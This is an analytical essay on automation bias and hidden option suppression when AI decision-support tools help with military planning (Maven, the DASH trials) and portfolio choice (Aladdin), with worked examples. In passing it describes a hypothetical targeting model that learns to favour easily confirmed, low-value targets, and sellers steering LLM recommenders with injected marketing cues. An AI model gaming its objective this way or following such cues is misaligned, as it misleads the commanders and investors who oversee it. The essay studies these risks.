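# Automation bias and the loss of alternative options in AI decision support for military and financial planning

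## Decision-support systems and how plans are made

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use these systems to track enemy movements, choose targets and draft plans. Pension funds, banks and asset managers use them to measure risk and decide what to buy and sell. Such systems have existed for decades. Those that use machine learning, and more recently the large language models behind chatbots, can draft entire plans, then compare and rank them, which staff used to do.

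Two things can go wrong when software does that work. Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants and discounting contrary evidence. Option suppression is removing, by design or by accident, an option that an informed overseer would have wanted to consider, without telling the overseer. The overseer is the person responsible for accepting, changing or rejecting the system's output. A general can approve a bad plan despite visible warning signs, or a mediocre one because a filter removed a better plan before he saw it. How likely each problem is depends a good deal on the stage of planning at which the software is used.

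### Where decision support ends

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines decision-support systems broadly, as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform a human decision. The definition covers advice on whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow. Some outputs only describe, for instance by classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while others recommend an action. The ICRC gives the example of a system that is 85% confident the vehicle is an enemy tank and proposes long-range artillery as the best response.

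Once switched on, an autonomous weapon picks targets and attacks them without further human action. An automatic trading system sends its own orders to the market, within limits set by its owner. A program that works out a better portfolio and emails the proposed trades to a manager is decision support. The same program becomes an automatic trading system if it is connected to an exchange and no longer needs the manager's approval. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws the military boundary at physical control, so steering a missile in its last seconds of flight or flying a swarm of drones falls outside decision support.

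In practice, the boundary between advice and execution is less clear. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies a system as AI decision support only if it performs six functions. It must take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user's role, let users build their own displays, share its store of knowledge, connect directly to other military systems, and automate many of the steps that carry out a decision. The last two functions go well beyond advice. A system that formats an order and sends it to the guns takes part in execution, even if an officer must approve it first.

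The distinction matters for policy because rules tend to cover weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not extend to software that generates target recommendations or gives commanders a ranked list of plans. They think the omission rests on the mistaken presumption that a tool which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact. An interviewee in Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* on the subject also says that such tools can enter at many points in a long decision process, and that outsiders struggle to track what part they played.

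### The military planning cycle

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) lists its seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them by wargaming, comparing them, approving one, and producing orders. A course of action is one complete candidate plan for reaching the objective. The contents of the Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* follow nearly the same order for joint campaigns, which involve several services.

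A division ordered to seize a town on the far side of a river might cross at a damaged bridge in the north, cross at a ford in the south, or wait two days for bridging equipment.

**Mission analysis.** The staff works out what the order requires, what forces and supplies it has, what the ground allows and what the enemy will probably do. Software can search and summarise thousands of reports and score rival explanations of the enemy's behaviour. Noll and McConnell describe a trial of such scoring at the Army's staff college. A student group without an intelligence officer gave Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, the documents of an exercise and then 40 updates. The model had to judge which of five possible plans the enemy was following. Its final estimate was 60–65% for one plan, 30–35% for a second and under 5% for the others.

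The students disagreed with part of this, giving more weight than Claude did to heavy bridging equipment that pointed towards the second plan. They let the model continue with its own assessment so they would have a contrary view to argue with. This is an attractive way of working, but the article doesn't report who turned out to be right, so it demonstrates the method without establishing its accuracy. The example also shows how much a summary can leave out. A commander who reads only the top line learns which enemy plan is most likely, but misses the table's estimate that a rival explanation has about one chance in three.

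**Developing courses of action.** The staff now drafts several plans of its own. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires, among other things, that the plans differ from one another and that each address all the tasks. Software can both generate plans and filter them. Probasco and colleagues list uses that governments and vendors have proposed, some of them already on sale, including generating courses of action and attacking their weak points. In a prototype that Noll and McConnell describe, separate copies of Claude play the sections of a staff, and a standing instruction requires the logistics section to check every course of action for feasibility. The check is sensible, but one wrong fuel figure could cause it to remove the southern ford from the plan.

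In the analysis step, also called wargaming, officers play each course of action forward against the enemy's likely replies. They look for points where the plan might have to change, and they use the commander's evaluation criteria. Simulation software can run many more games than a staff can. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, has made AI-enabled simulation one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. How far to trust the results depends on what the software simulates. Weapon trajectories obey known physics, but Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models without that physical basis had ever been adequately validated. They want extra scrutiny for any tool that forecasts whether a plan will succeed.

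Human staffs often skimp on this step even without software. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper by trainers who observe division exercises, describes staffs that go from drafting a plan to picking targets without a wargame, or that squeeze drafting and wargaming into one meeting. A division's plans cell has nine authorised posts. The trainers estimate that a properly manned cell needs about two days for the full process, and they call completing it every day unrealistic, especially with more than one course of action. An AI planning tool should therefore be compared with a tired cell of nine people who may have tested only one plan, or none. A fast tool could let them run the wargame they now skip, but it could equally help them produce plans faster without one.

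**Comparison and approval.** The staff scores the surviving plans against the commander's criteria and recommends one. Software can do the scoring instantly, but someone has to decide how many hours of delay are worth how many casualties, and changing those weights can reverse the ranking. The commander then approves a plan, alters it or sends the staff back to work. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that analytic aids reach a firm limit here, since no algorithm can decide what deserves priority when a force cannot meet every demand on it. That seems right about who has the authority to set priorities, but a program's default weights can still influence the choice because they already imply a set of priorities.

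**Orders.** Once the commander has chosen, the staff turns the plan into instructions for each unit, and software can draft and format them.

Air strike planning shows why armed forces want decision-support systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle in which planners match hundreds of targets to weapons, the weapons to aircraft, and the aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. Planners have done much of this coordination with spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync. The best match is often unavailable for some of the targets, so planners have to repeat the matching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocating aircraft to the scheduling problems that parcel companies already solve with algorithms, but they hold that software cannot replace the judgment of the people who plan individual missions. Nobody could look at every possible combination at this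 scale, so people or software must filter the options.

### An investment committee changes a portfolio

A financial decision goes through similar stages with fewer people and more arithmetic. Suppose a pension fund holds 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds, and its investment committee is wondering whether to hold fewer shares. (The figures that follow are invented.)

The committee starts from its mandate, which sets the return it needs, the risk it may take, the cash it must keep for pensions and the assets it may not hold. Software summarises the current holdings and flags any breach of it. Analysts then supply forecasts. For example, they might expect shares to return 7% a year with a volatility (the usual size of the yearly swings) of 16%, and bonds to return 3% with a volatility of 6%, with a correlation of 0.2 between the two.

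Next come the candidates. A common method, mean-variance optimisation, searches the permitted mixes for the one with the highest score, where

score = expected return − (λ/2) × variance.

Variance is the square of the portfolio's volatility, and λ represents the fund's aversion to risk. With λ at 3, the program recommends 59% in shares, close to the fund's current 60%. With λ at 3.6, it recommends 50%. The proposal can therefore depend on a setting that few committee members would recognise. Even at 3.6, the existing 60/40 portfolio scores only about 0.04 percentage points a year below the recommended one, and trading costs might well cancel out that difference. A committee that receives only the recommended mix does not learn that keeping the current portfolio was nearly as good.

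Then the risk staff tests the proposal against bad years. If shares fall 30% while bonds gain 5%, the old portfolio loses 16% and the new one 12.5%, so the change looks well worth making. If shares fall 20% and bonds fall 15%, the losses are 18% and 17.5%, so the change makes little difference. Software calculates these losses instantly for any number of scenarios. An analyst, or whoever set the defaults, chooses which scenarios appear in the committee's papers.

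The staff then compares the candidates on return, risk, cost and ease of sale, and writes a paper with a recommendation. The committee votes, traders carry out the change, and the software goes back to monitoring the limits.

### How much the computer leaves open

In every case so far, the overseer still decides, but what the overseer sees varies enormously. Engineers describe this variation with a ten-level scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original in 1978, and Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, used it in a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support. At level 1 the computer gives no help. Levels 2 to 5 matter for decision support, and the river crossing shows how they differ.

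| Level | What the computer does | What the division commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Every site, timing and feint the program can represent, perhaps hundreds |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Three plans, and nothing about the rest unless the designers provided for it |
| 4 | Suggests one | One plan, possibly with reasons |
| 5 | Carries out that one if the person approves | One plan and a request for approval, after which the orders go out |

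At level 6, the computer acts unless someone vetoes it in time. At higher levels it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without involving people.

Even at level 2, the list of options includes only actions the software was built to consider. If nobody included waiting as a possible action, the commander can scroll through hundreds of crossings and never see the option of staying put for two days. By level 4, the commander is judging whether a single plan is acceptable rather than choosing the best of several. The ICRC is most concerned about systems that merge many separate analyses into a single output of this kind, because a person who once took part in each analysis can then only accept or reject the combined result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write more generally that these systems structure "the decision space before the human enters it".

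Human staffs also narrow the options. A commander who receives three plans from his officers is already at something like level 3, and he would not want three hundred. He can ask a major why she dropped the southern ford, but he can get such an explanation from software only if its makers kept a record.

A single session can also move between levels, sometimes at the user's request. In an illustration from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, and one analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst has the system redo the options using only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The analyst has knowingly narrowed the options, and the system shows the drawbacks by including a new estimate of civilian harm and a warning that the available munition has a larger blast radius.

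### Maven Smart System and Aladdin

Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, is the best-known American military example. It combines intelligence, sensor reports and the positions of friendly units in one shared picture, and helps users select targets. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a system of this type would work at level 4 by reporting likely threats and their priority to an artillery officer at corps headquarters and suggesting the units best placed to engage them. Maven reaches level 5 because, once a person approves, it passes the target information and fire orders to the artillery itself.

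Maven's first trial with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to the same study, 20 people were using it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. That comparison covers only the number of staff, not the quality of the targets they chose. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command held licences by early 2026. Press reports have since linked it to the pace of American strikes in the 2026 Iran war. The Department of War also wants to use AI earlier in the planning cycle. Another of its seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to support decisions from campaign planning to the strike.

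Aladdin is a rough counterpart in finance. BlackRock, the asset manager, built it to run its own portfolios and sells it to other institutions, including insurers and pension funds. It keeps a firm's holdings, risk calculations, trading and record-keeping on one platform. A portfolio manager can enter a trade she is considering, see how it would change the portfolio's risk, simulate the result in a market crash, and check it against the client's rules before placing an order. In this ordinary use, the manager proposes a trade and the software tests it, the reverse of a Maven fire mission. If she runs an optimiser on the same data, the program picks a portfolio and she judges it.

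## How options disappear before anyone chooses

A portfolio manager reviewing an optimiser's proposal may misjudge it. She may also judge it correctly and still do badly because she was never shown a better portfolio. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes these two failures in military targeting. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and picking the wrong one because he gives too much weight to the system's recommendation. In the triage trap, the system filters out the competing targets and shows the commander a single "best" one, which he can only approve or refuse.

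Talbert contrasts the triage trap with the case of American Patriot missile crews in 2003, who trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. The crews could have avoided the error by better weighing the observations they had, but people cannot weigh an option that is missing. Talbert therefore thinks that teaching people to distrust software will not solve the triage trap, and that doctrine has to specify what a system must display.

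He also insists that the problem lies in institutions, not software, because a command that rewards only speed will leave the choice to the filter. He is partly right, since institutions decide how much narrowing they will tolerate, but some of the mechanisms below would operate even in a headquarters that never rushed its decisions.

Talbert's distinction needs a qualification, because every screen leaves out almost all possible options, including ones nobody would miss, such as crossing a river by hot-air balloon. An omission counts as option suppression only if an informed overseer would have wanted to consider the option and nobody told her it was missing.

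Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give a formal definition of something close to this. They study software that shows a person a short list of possible labels for a picture and requires her to pick from the list. In their account, the software does harm when

ŷ = y and y ∉ C(x),

where x is the picture, y the right label, ŷ the label the person would choose unaided, and C(x) the list. In words, she would have been right on her own, but the list lacks the right answer. The formula assumes that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one while the right answer is still on it, which no experiment can verify directly.

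The researchers applied the formula to judgments from a collection of 32,431, in which 145 people had labelled distorted pictures using 16 possible labels. They left out the most distorted pictures, on which people did poorly. Every setting that shortened the lists did some harm, and the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded a limit of one harmful case in a hundred. Accuracy and harm rose together over part of the range, so a designer who looks only at average accuracy will accept some of this harm without noticing. The formula needs a known right answer, which military campaigns usually lack. It also doesn't account for whether anyone told the person what was missing.

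### Hard cases

Suppose a program drops every river crossing that the division cannot carry out. This filter is harmless when the limit is physical and certain, because a commander has no wish to study a crossing that needs boats he doesn't have. But feasibility judgments are often estimates. The program might drop the southern ford because it estimates that the division would be 5% short of fuel, when the commander could get the extra fuel with one phone call. If somebody could lift the limit, or the figure behind it is doubtful, the commander needs a note saying what the program dropped and why.

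An option on page six of a list is harder to classify because the software has not removed it. A commander who has time to read the whole list but stops at page one is trusting the ranking too much, which is automation bias. If the commander has only forty seconds to approve a strike, the option on page six is effectively unavailable. Talbert makes a similar point about press reports on the Israeli targeting system Lavender, though he notes that the reports are politically contested. According to those reports, alternatives either never reached the reviewer or were present only in name. A workable test is whether the overseer knew about the other pages and had time to read them. If not, the case should be classified as suppression.

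Summaries can also remove options. One analyst tells the pension fund's committee to sell shares now, another says to hold them until spring, and software condenses the two recommendations into "reduce shares gradually". The committee then considers a plan neither analyst proposed instead of the two original options. This is suppression unless the committee can see that the summary merged two opposing proposals.

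A program may also have no way to represent doing nothing. Nobody removed that option, but the definition of suppression covers accidents of design. Almost any commander or committee can wait, so designers who leave waiting out have excluded an option that everyone knows about. If a program lacks a ruse that neither the designers nor the staff ever thought of, that is a failure of imagination, and calling it suppression would make the term too broad to be useful.

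### Five options, three shown

A hypothetical example shows what can be lost when an option is missing. A planning system compares five options, four plans and waiting, under two scenarios, A and B. It gives B a 20% chance, calculates each option's expected value (its average payoff, weighted by the chance of each scenario) and shows the overseer the three options with the highest values.

| Option | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Expected value, B at 20% | Expected value, B at 40% |
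|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Plan 2 | 98 | 2 | 78.8 | 59.6 |
| Plan 3 | 97 | 0 | 77.6 | 58.2 |
| Plan 4 | 80 | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| Waiting | 50 | 80 | 56 | 62 |

The overseer sees only plans 1, 2 and 3. If the system's estimate is right, she loses nothing, because plan 1 is the best. But if B's true chance is 40%, the best plan on her screen is worth 60, which is less than plan 4, at 72, and less than even waiting.

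If p is the chance of B, plan 1 is worth 100 − 100p and plan 4 is worth 80 − 20p, so plan 4 is worth more once p exceeds 25%. An error of only five percentage points in the system's estimate is enough to make the recommendation wrong.

Suppose the overseer is careful and distrusts the 20% estimate for B. She raises it to 40% and recalculates the three plans she was shown. Plan 1 still comes first, and it stays first until B reaches 50%, so she reasonably concludes that the recommendation hardly depends on the estimate. Her review has made her more confident in the wrong plan, and no review limited to those three plans can recover the 12 points.

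The list's three options are also poorly chosen. Plan 3 never does better than plan 1 in either scenario, and plan 2 is not the best of the five options at any value of p. A three-option list of plan 1, plan 4 and waiting would have included the best option for every p. Plan 1 is best up to 25%, plan 4 from 25% to 60%, and waiting above 60%.

Showing plan 4 doesn't oblige anyone to choose it. If B's chance really is 20%, choosing plan 4 gives up four points, and an overseer who trusts the estimate should pick plan 1.

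### Objectives and constraints

A planning program needs constraints, which rule options out, and an objective, which defines what to maximise. Hard constraints usually apply first. If someone enters "cross before dawn tomorrow", the program never scores a two-day wait, however many casualties waiting would prevent. It then scores the remaining options on the objective, and anything the objective leaves out doesn't affect the score. If the objective includes only ground gained and losses suffered, a plan gets no credit for keeping an ally in the war.

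Engineers who plan power systems have written about this problem at length. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) argues that optimizing for several objectives at once is not enough, because the modeller still has to know all the objectives and be able to express them. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) adds that plans that cost slightly more may do better on aims outside the model, such as risk or public acceptance. Plan 4 is similar for an overseer who gives disaster more weight than the formula does. By the system's estimate, it gives up four points of expected value and gains 60 points of protection in scenario B.

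The best plan may also score higher than the next few by less than the error in the inputs. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes problems with many feasible solutions whose scores differ by much less than the uncertainty in the problem. The pension fund's choice between 60% and 50% in shares was such a problem, since nobody can forecast the return on shares precisely enough to tell which is better.

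Someone may also set the objective slightly wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above high-value ones. An enemy headquarters hidden in a wood would then rank below a row of parked trucks. They say experiments with advanced models have produced failures of this general type, but they present the targeting case only as a possibility.

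The War on the Rocks article on priorities makes a related complaint that AI-generated plans smooth out differences and average the focus of effort. Such plans are balanced and easy to defend, and the author has watched staffs accept them instead of making a decision. A plan that strips the north of troops in order to win in the south may be what the situation needs, but the program has no basis for choosing it unless someone has already decided that the south matters more.

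### Ranking and cut-offs

Once the options have scores, the program sorts them and shortens the list. Many programs also discard options earlier. A program that builds plans step by step may keep only the most promising beginnings, because the number of possible continuations grows too fast to follow them all. Waiting for bridging equipment scores badly after the first day, when the division has gained no ground, so the program may discard that option before reaching the third day, when waiting starts to help.

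Limiting the list to a fixed number of plans tends to fill it with near-copies, as happened with plans 2 and 3. Operations researchers address this with modelling to generate alternatives, a method that dates to work by Brill and colleagues in 1982. The program finds the best solution and then searches for others that score nearly as well but have a different structure. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) explains that this raises the chance of satisfying aims that nobody put in the model. It also warns that the search does not ensure that the alternatives reflect what the people affected care about.

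Most of these methods re-run the model many times using rules of thumb, and reviews cited in *ORACLE* (2025) found that the results rarely come with any guarantee of coverage or diversity. *ORACLE* proposes a method that maps the whole near-optimal region to a chosen precision, but only for convex models, in which any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted. For example, if a simple portfolio can hold 50% or 60% in shares, it can also hold 55%. Choosing between a bridge and a ford for a river crossing doesn't meet this condition, because sending half the division to each is a third plan with problems of its own.

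Ranking can hide evidence as well as plans. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, his team used AI to watch a hotel's cameras for a role-player from the opposing side. The role-player left by a side exit in a simple disguise, head lowered, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others where it had more confident matches. When another sensor later suggested that the role-player had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The system had not malfunctioned. This is one anecdote, but the analyst could find the departure only because the footage still existed and the other sensor had prompted a second look.

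### Familiar plans

A language model writes a plan by predicting text one piece at a time. It is more likely to produce plans that resemble many examples in its training data, and it may never produce unusual ones. An unusual plan can therefore be missing from the options even if no filter removed it.

The clearest evidence comes from business strategy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and other models on seven common dilemmas. The models mostly preferred making a distinctive product over competing on a standard one, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Facts about the company made little difference to their choices. Levina (2026) summarises the work as showing that, in thousands of simulations, the models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable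 strategies. Because the models were choosing between two sides of a dilemma, these results show a skewed ranking, not a missing option. The less fashionable option disappears when a later step keeps only the top-ranked ones.

A similar skew appears when people ask for recommendations. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models repeatedly put artificial intelligence at the top of ranked lists in several domains. The paper mentions that people now consult such models about investing. A fund that asks for five promising sectors might get AI first for reasons that have little to do with expected returns.

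*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) shows that good information can override a model's preference for familiar options, at least for goods with ratings and specifications. When models chose between well-known and unknown brands of otherwise identical products, the well-known brands won almost every time. Any difference in quality ended that dominance, and the product's characteristics then explained 82% of the variation in the recommendations. The strategy results look less encouraging, possibly because a description of a company's circumstances is harder to compare than a product rating. Military plans are more like company strategies than consumer goods in this respect. An unfamiliar plan is also likely to come with less evidence, because few people have tried it.

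Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider a military system whose trainers reward it for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine". It might do well in exercises but perform badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics, since its training data could hardly have included them.

### Summaries that erase disagreement

Suppose the 20% chance of scenario B is the average of five analysts' estimates, and four of them say 10% while the fifth says 60%. If the four are right, plan 1 is worth 90 and plan 4 is worth 78. If the fifth is right, plan 1 is worth 40 and plan 4 is worth 68. Any overseer would want to know about this disagreement, but a summary that reads "B is unlikely, about 20%" leaves it out, and the ranking program uses the 20% as though all five analysts had agreed on it.

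*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries by 18 language models represent minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether their view differed from most people's. They scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who considered themselves a minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When they instead used software to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

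So the effect is real but modest. The scores also come from another model trained on human ratings, and its correlation with those ratings was about 0.48, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. People who saw themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly, with phrases like "I'm not sure", and the paper suggests that such wording makes an opinion easier to overlook. This is worrying for intelligence work, because a conscientious analyst who dissents from her colleagues will probably hedge in the same way.

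*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that many summarisers treat the frequency of a claim as a sign of its importance, and that models summarising conflicting scientific evidence may drift towards a false consensus. Some of the bias may come from this reliance on frequency. For example, ten reports that repeat one intercepted message would outweigh a report from a single patrol that saw the bridge.

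Small losses add up when summaries feed other summaries. Suppose a dissenting report has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, and four summaries lie between the patrol and the general. Its chance of reaching him is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Developers can reduce the skew. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) presents a training method that makes summaries more balanced. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, who wrote it, warn that a summary that overrepresents bad reviews can lead buyers to disregard good products.

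### Deliberate exclusion

Sometimes people remove an option deliberately, which is suppression if the overseer doesn't know about it. A commander who tells his staff not to plan an attack through the town isn't suppressing an option, because he is the overseer and knows what he has excluded. It would be suppression if corps headquarters put the same rule into the division's software and nobody told the division commander. Similarly, a designer could leave out retreat because the customer finds it defeatist, or a vendor that also sells drones could leave out plans that don't use them. When options are suppressed in these ways, the overseer can't tell from the list that anything is missing.

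Outsiders can also influence what a model recommends. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that sellers can do this by adding marketing, popularity or authority cues to the text the model reads. In war, the enemy has the strongest motive to interfere. Talbert cites open-source accounts of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from the real weapons. By those accounts, the side that fired at the decoys lost about half its force. If a system shows only its top ten targets, ten convincing decoys are enough to keep every real gun off the screen.

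Some strategists recommend deliberately limiting an adversary's possible responses. A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University describes doing this by filtering information and controlling the order in which options appear. A force that plans to use these methods should expect others to try them in return.

### Human staffs filter too

One objection is that nobody can plan without discarding options, and that human staffs also discard them for bad reasons as well as good ones, including habit, fatigue and a commander's known dislikes. Fortune (2026), reporting on the strategy experiments, suggested that AI advice may be an old problem in a new medium, and quoted the researchers' comparison of a language model to a newly graduated MBA or junior consultant. On this view, the machine only has to filter options better than the people it replaces.

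There is good evidence that narrowing can help. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. At every step, the player chose one burning tile to put out on a grid of 100. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only those whose scores, after rescaling and a small random boost, were within a set distance ε of the best score. With ε at 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with ε near 0 the agent in effect made the choice.

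Players did best with ε at about 0.1. Their reward, which counts every tile that catches fire as a loss, was then 29.65% better than that of people who played without help and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent playing alone. The restriction stopped people from making their worst mistakes but left them enough freedom to correct some of the agent's mistakes.

The players could not overrule the filter. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that systems are designed this way because letting people choose from outside the set would make good results depend on their knowing when to do so, which is a difficult skill.

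This result shows that narrowing isn't always bad, but it isn't a case of option suppression, because the forbidden tiles stayed on the map in a faded colour and players always knew what the software had ruled out. The agent and the players also had the same goal, with no ally to satisfy and no aim missing from the formula. The researchers could play 16,000 rounds to find the best value of ε, whereas a division crosses the river only once. They call the game a toy and ask for tests on real tasks. An average gain is also compatible with the finding from the picture-labelling data that every narrowing made some people miss an answer they would otherwise have got right.

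Whether software filters options worse than a staff does depends largely on how an organisation uses it. Its biases can spread further, because a major who dislikes fords spoils the plans of one division, while a default setting that penalises fords affects every headquarters that runs the software, perhaps many times a day. The software's rejections are also harder to see, because no colleague remembers the discarded plan and can bring it up later.

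The most serious difference may be that staffs using the same program overlook the same options. Suppose ten divisions face similar rivers, and each staff has an even chance of overlooking the best crossing. If they err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If all ten rely on one program that has an even chance of overlooking it, the chance is one in two. Real staffs train at the same schools and use the same manuals, so their errors are not independent and the actual difference is smaller. The same arithmetic applies to investment firms that buy the same software.

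However, software can be more consistent than people. The ICRC report notes that supporters regard decision-support systems as faster, more comprehensive and less prone to error than manual methods. A rule-based filter treats the same input the same way however tired the staff are, so an inspector can test it. Machine-learning systems may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs, which weakens this advantage. Speed could also help. The report cites a 2003 study in which a tool for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. If staff spent one of the saved hours reviewing the rejected plans, they would probably find some of the good ones.

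Software can also keep a complete log of the options it dropped, which few human staffs do. In the five-option example, one line would be enough: "Plan 4, rank 4, 1.6 points below the cut, enters the top three if B exceeds 22%." An overseer who read that would ask how sure anyone was about the 20%. The log covers only options that the program generated and then removed, so it cannot include a plan that a language model never drafted. It also will not show that four analysts disagreed with a fifth unless somebody kept their separate estimates.

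## Number and variety of options in AI-assisted planning

A program that drafts hundreds of plans can still miss a good one if the plans are too similar. A staff that considers crossing a river in the north, crossing in the south or waiting has three options. Software that writes 6,000 timetables for the northern crossing gives the commander many more plans but leaves out the southern crossing and waiting. Claims that AI widens or narrows choice often confuse the number of options with their variety.

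### A simple measure of variety

One way to measure variety is to describe every plan by the same features and count the features on which two plans differ:

d(i, j) = features on which plans i and j differ ÷ features compared.

The mean distance between the plans is the average of d over all pairs. It is 0 if all the plans are identical and 1 if every pair differs on everything.

Suppose a plan for a river crossing has five features: the site, the day, the leading battalion, the start time and the order of artillery fire. A staff offers three plans that differ only in site and day: the northern bridge tomorrow, the southern ford tomorrow, and a crossing in the centre in two days, when bridging equipment arrives. The software combines 10 possible leading battalions, 20 start times and 30 artillery sequences to make 6,000 plans, all of which use the northern bridge tomorrow.

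| | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 3 | 6,000 |
| Mean distance, all five features | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Mean distance, site and day only | 0.83 | 0 |
| Distinct combinations of site and day | 3 | 1 |

The software's list looks more varied when all five features are compared, because its plans nearly always differ in several details. But its plans all share the same site and day. How varied the list appears depends on which features are counted, so someone who understands the operation should choose them, preferably before seeing the lists.

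The last row counts clusters, which are groups of plans that share a main idea. This count includes rare options that barely affect an average. If one of the 6,000 plans used the southern ford, the mean distance on site and day would stay very close to zero, but the number of clusters would rise to two. An absurd plan can also add a cluster, so the most useful figure for a commander is probably the number of clusters that contain at least one workable plan.

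### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best-known evidence that AI widens choice comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these trials, software teams from industry and the Air Force build tools for one step of battle management, and military crews try them in simulated operations. The Air Force sponsors the trials and supplies nearly all the published figures.

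The 2025 DASH-2 experiment focused on matching weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without it. In one hour, two vendors' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem.

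About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, although a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, about 90 options in a list of 300 would be invalid. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A planner would immediately notice a tank on an air mission, but catching a poorly chosen sensor takes expertise, and few staffs could check 300 options that closely. However, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the trials, told DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, that the software's error rates were comparable to human ones.

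The size of the increase is also uncertain. Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is only about three times as many plans. Breaking Defense calculated from these figures that the software worked 400 times faster, whereas Ohlund said it was 16 times faster. The two officers may have been describing different tasks or counting over different periods, but the published accounts don't explain the difference.

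Henley says the final demonstrations measured "speed, quantity, and quality", which leaves out variety. The task also restricted variety, because the tools had to find the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. This excluded leaving the target alone or watching it to see who visited. Ten aircraft, six munitions and five attack times would give 300 options for one target, all of them air strikes. Such a list is still useful because a commander who loses an aircraft can immediately find a replacement in it. Ohlund also valued the volume because it would let commanders carry out several strikes at the same time.

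DASH-3, in September 2025, gave the crews more open-ended problems. These ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically needed about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best software reached 97%, and the tools could generate plans in under a minute.

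This compares the best of several tools with what appears to be a typical human crew. Ohlund gave Breaking Defense more reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had converted all the data into a format its program could use. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in real operations.

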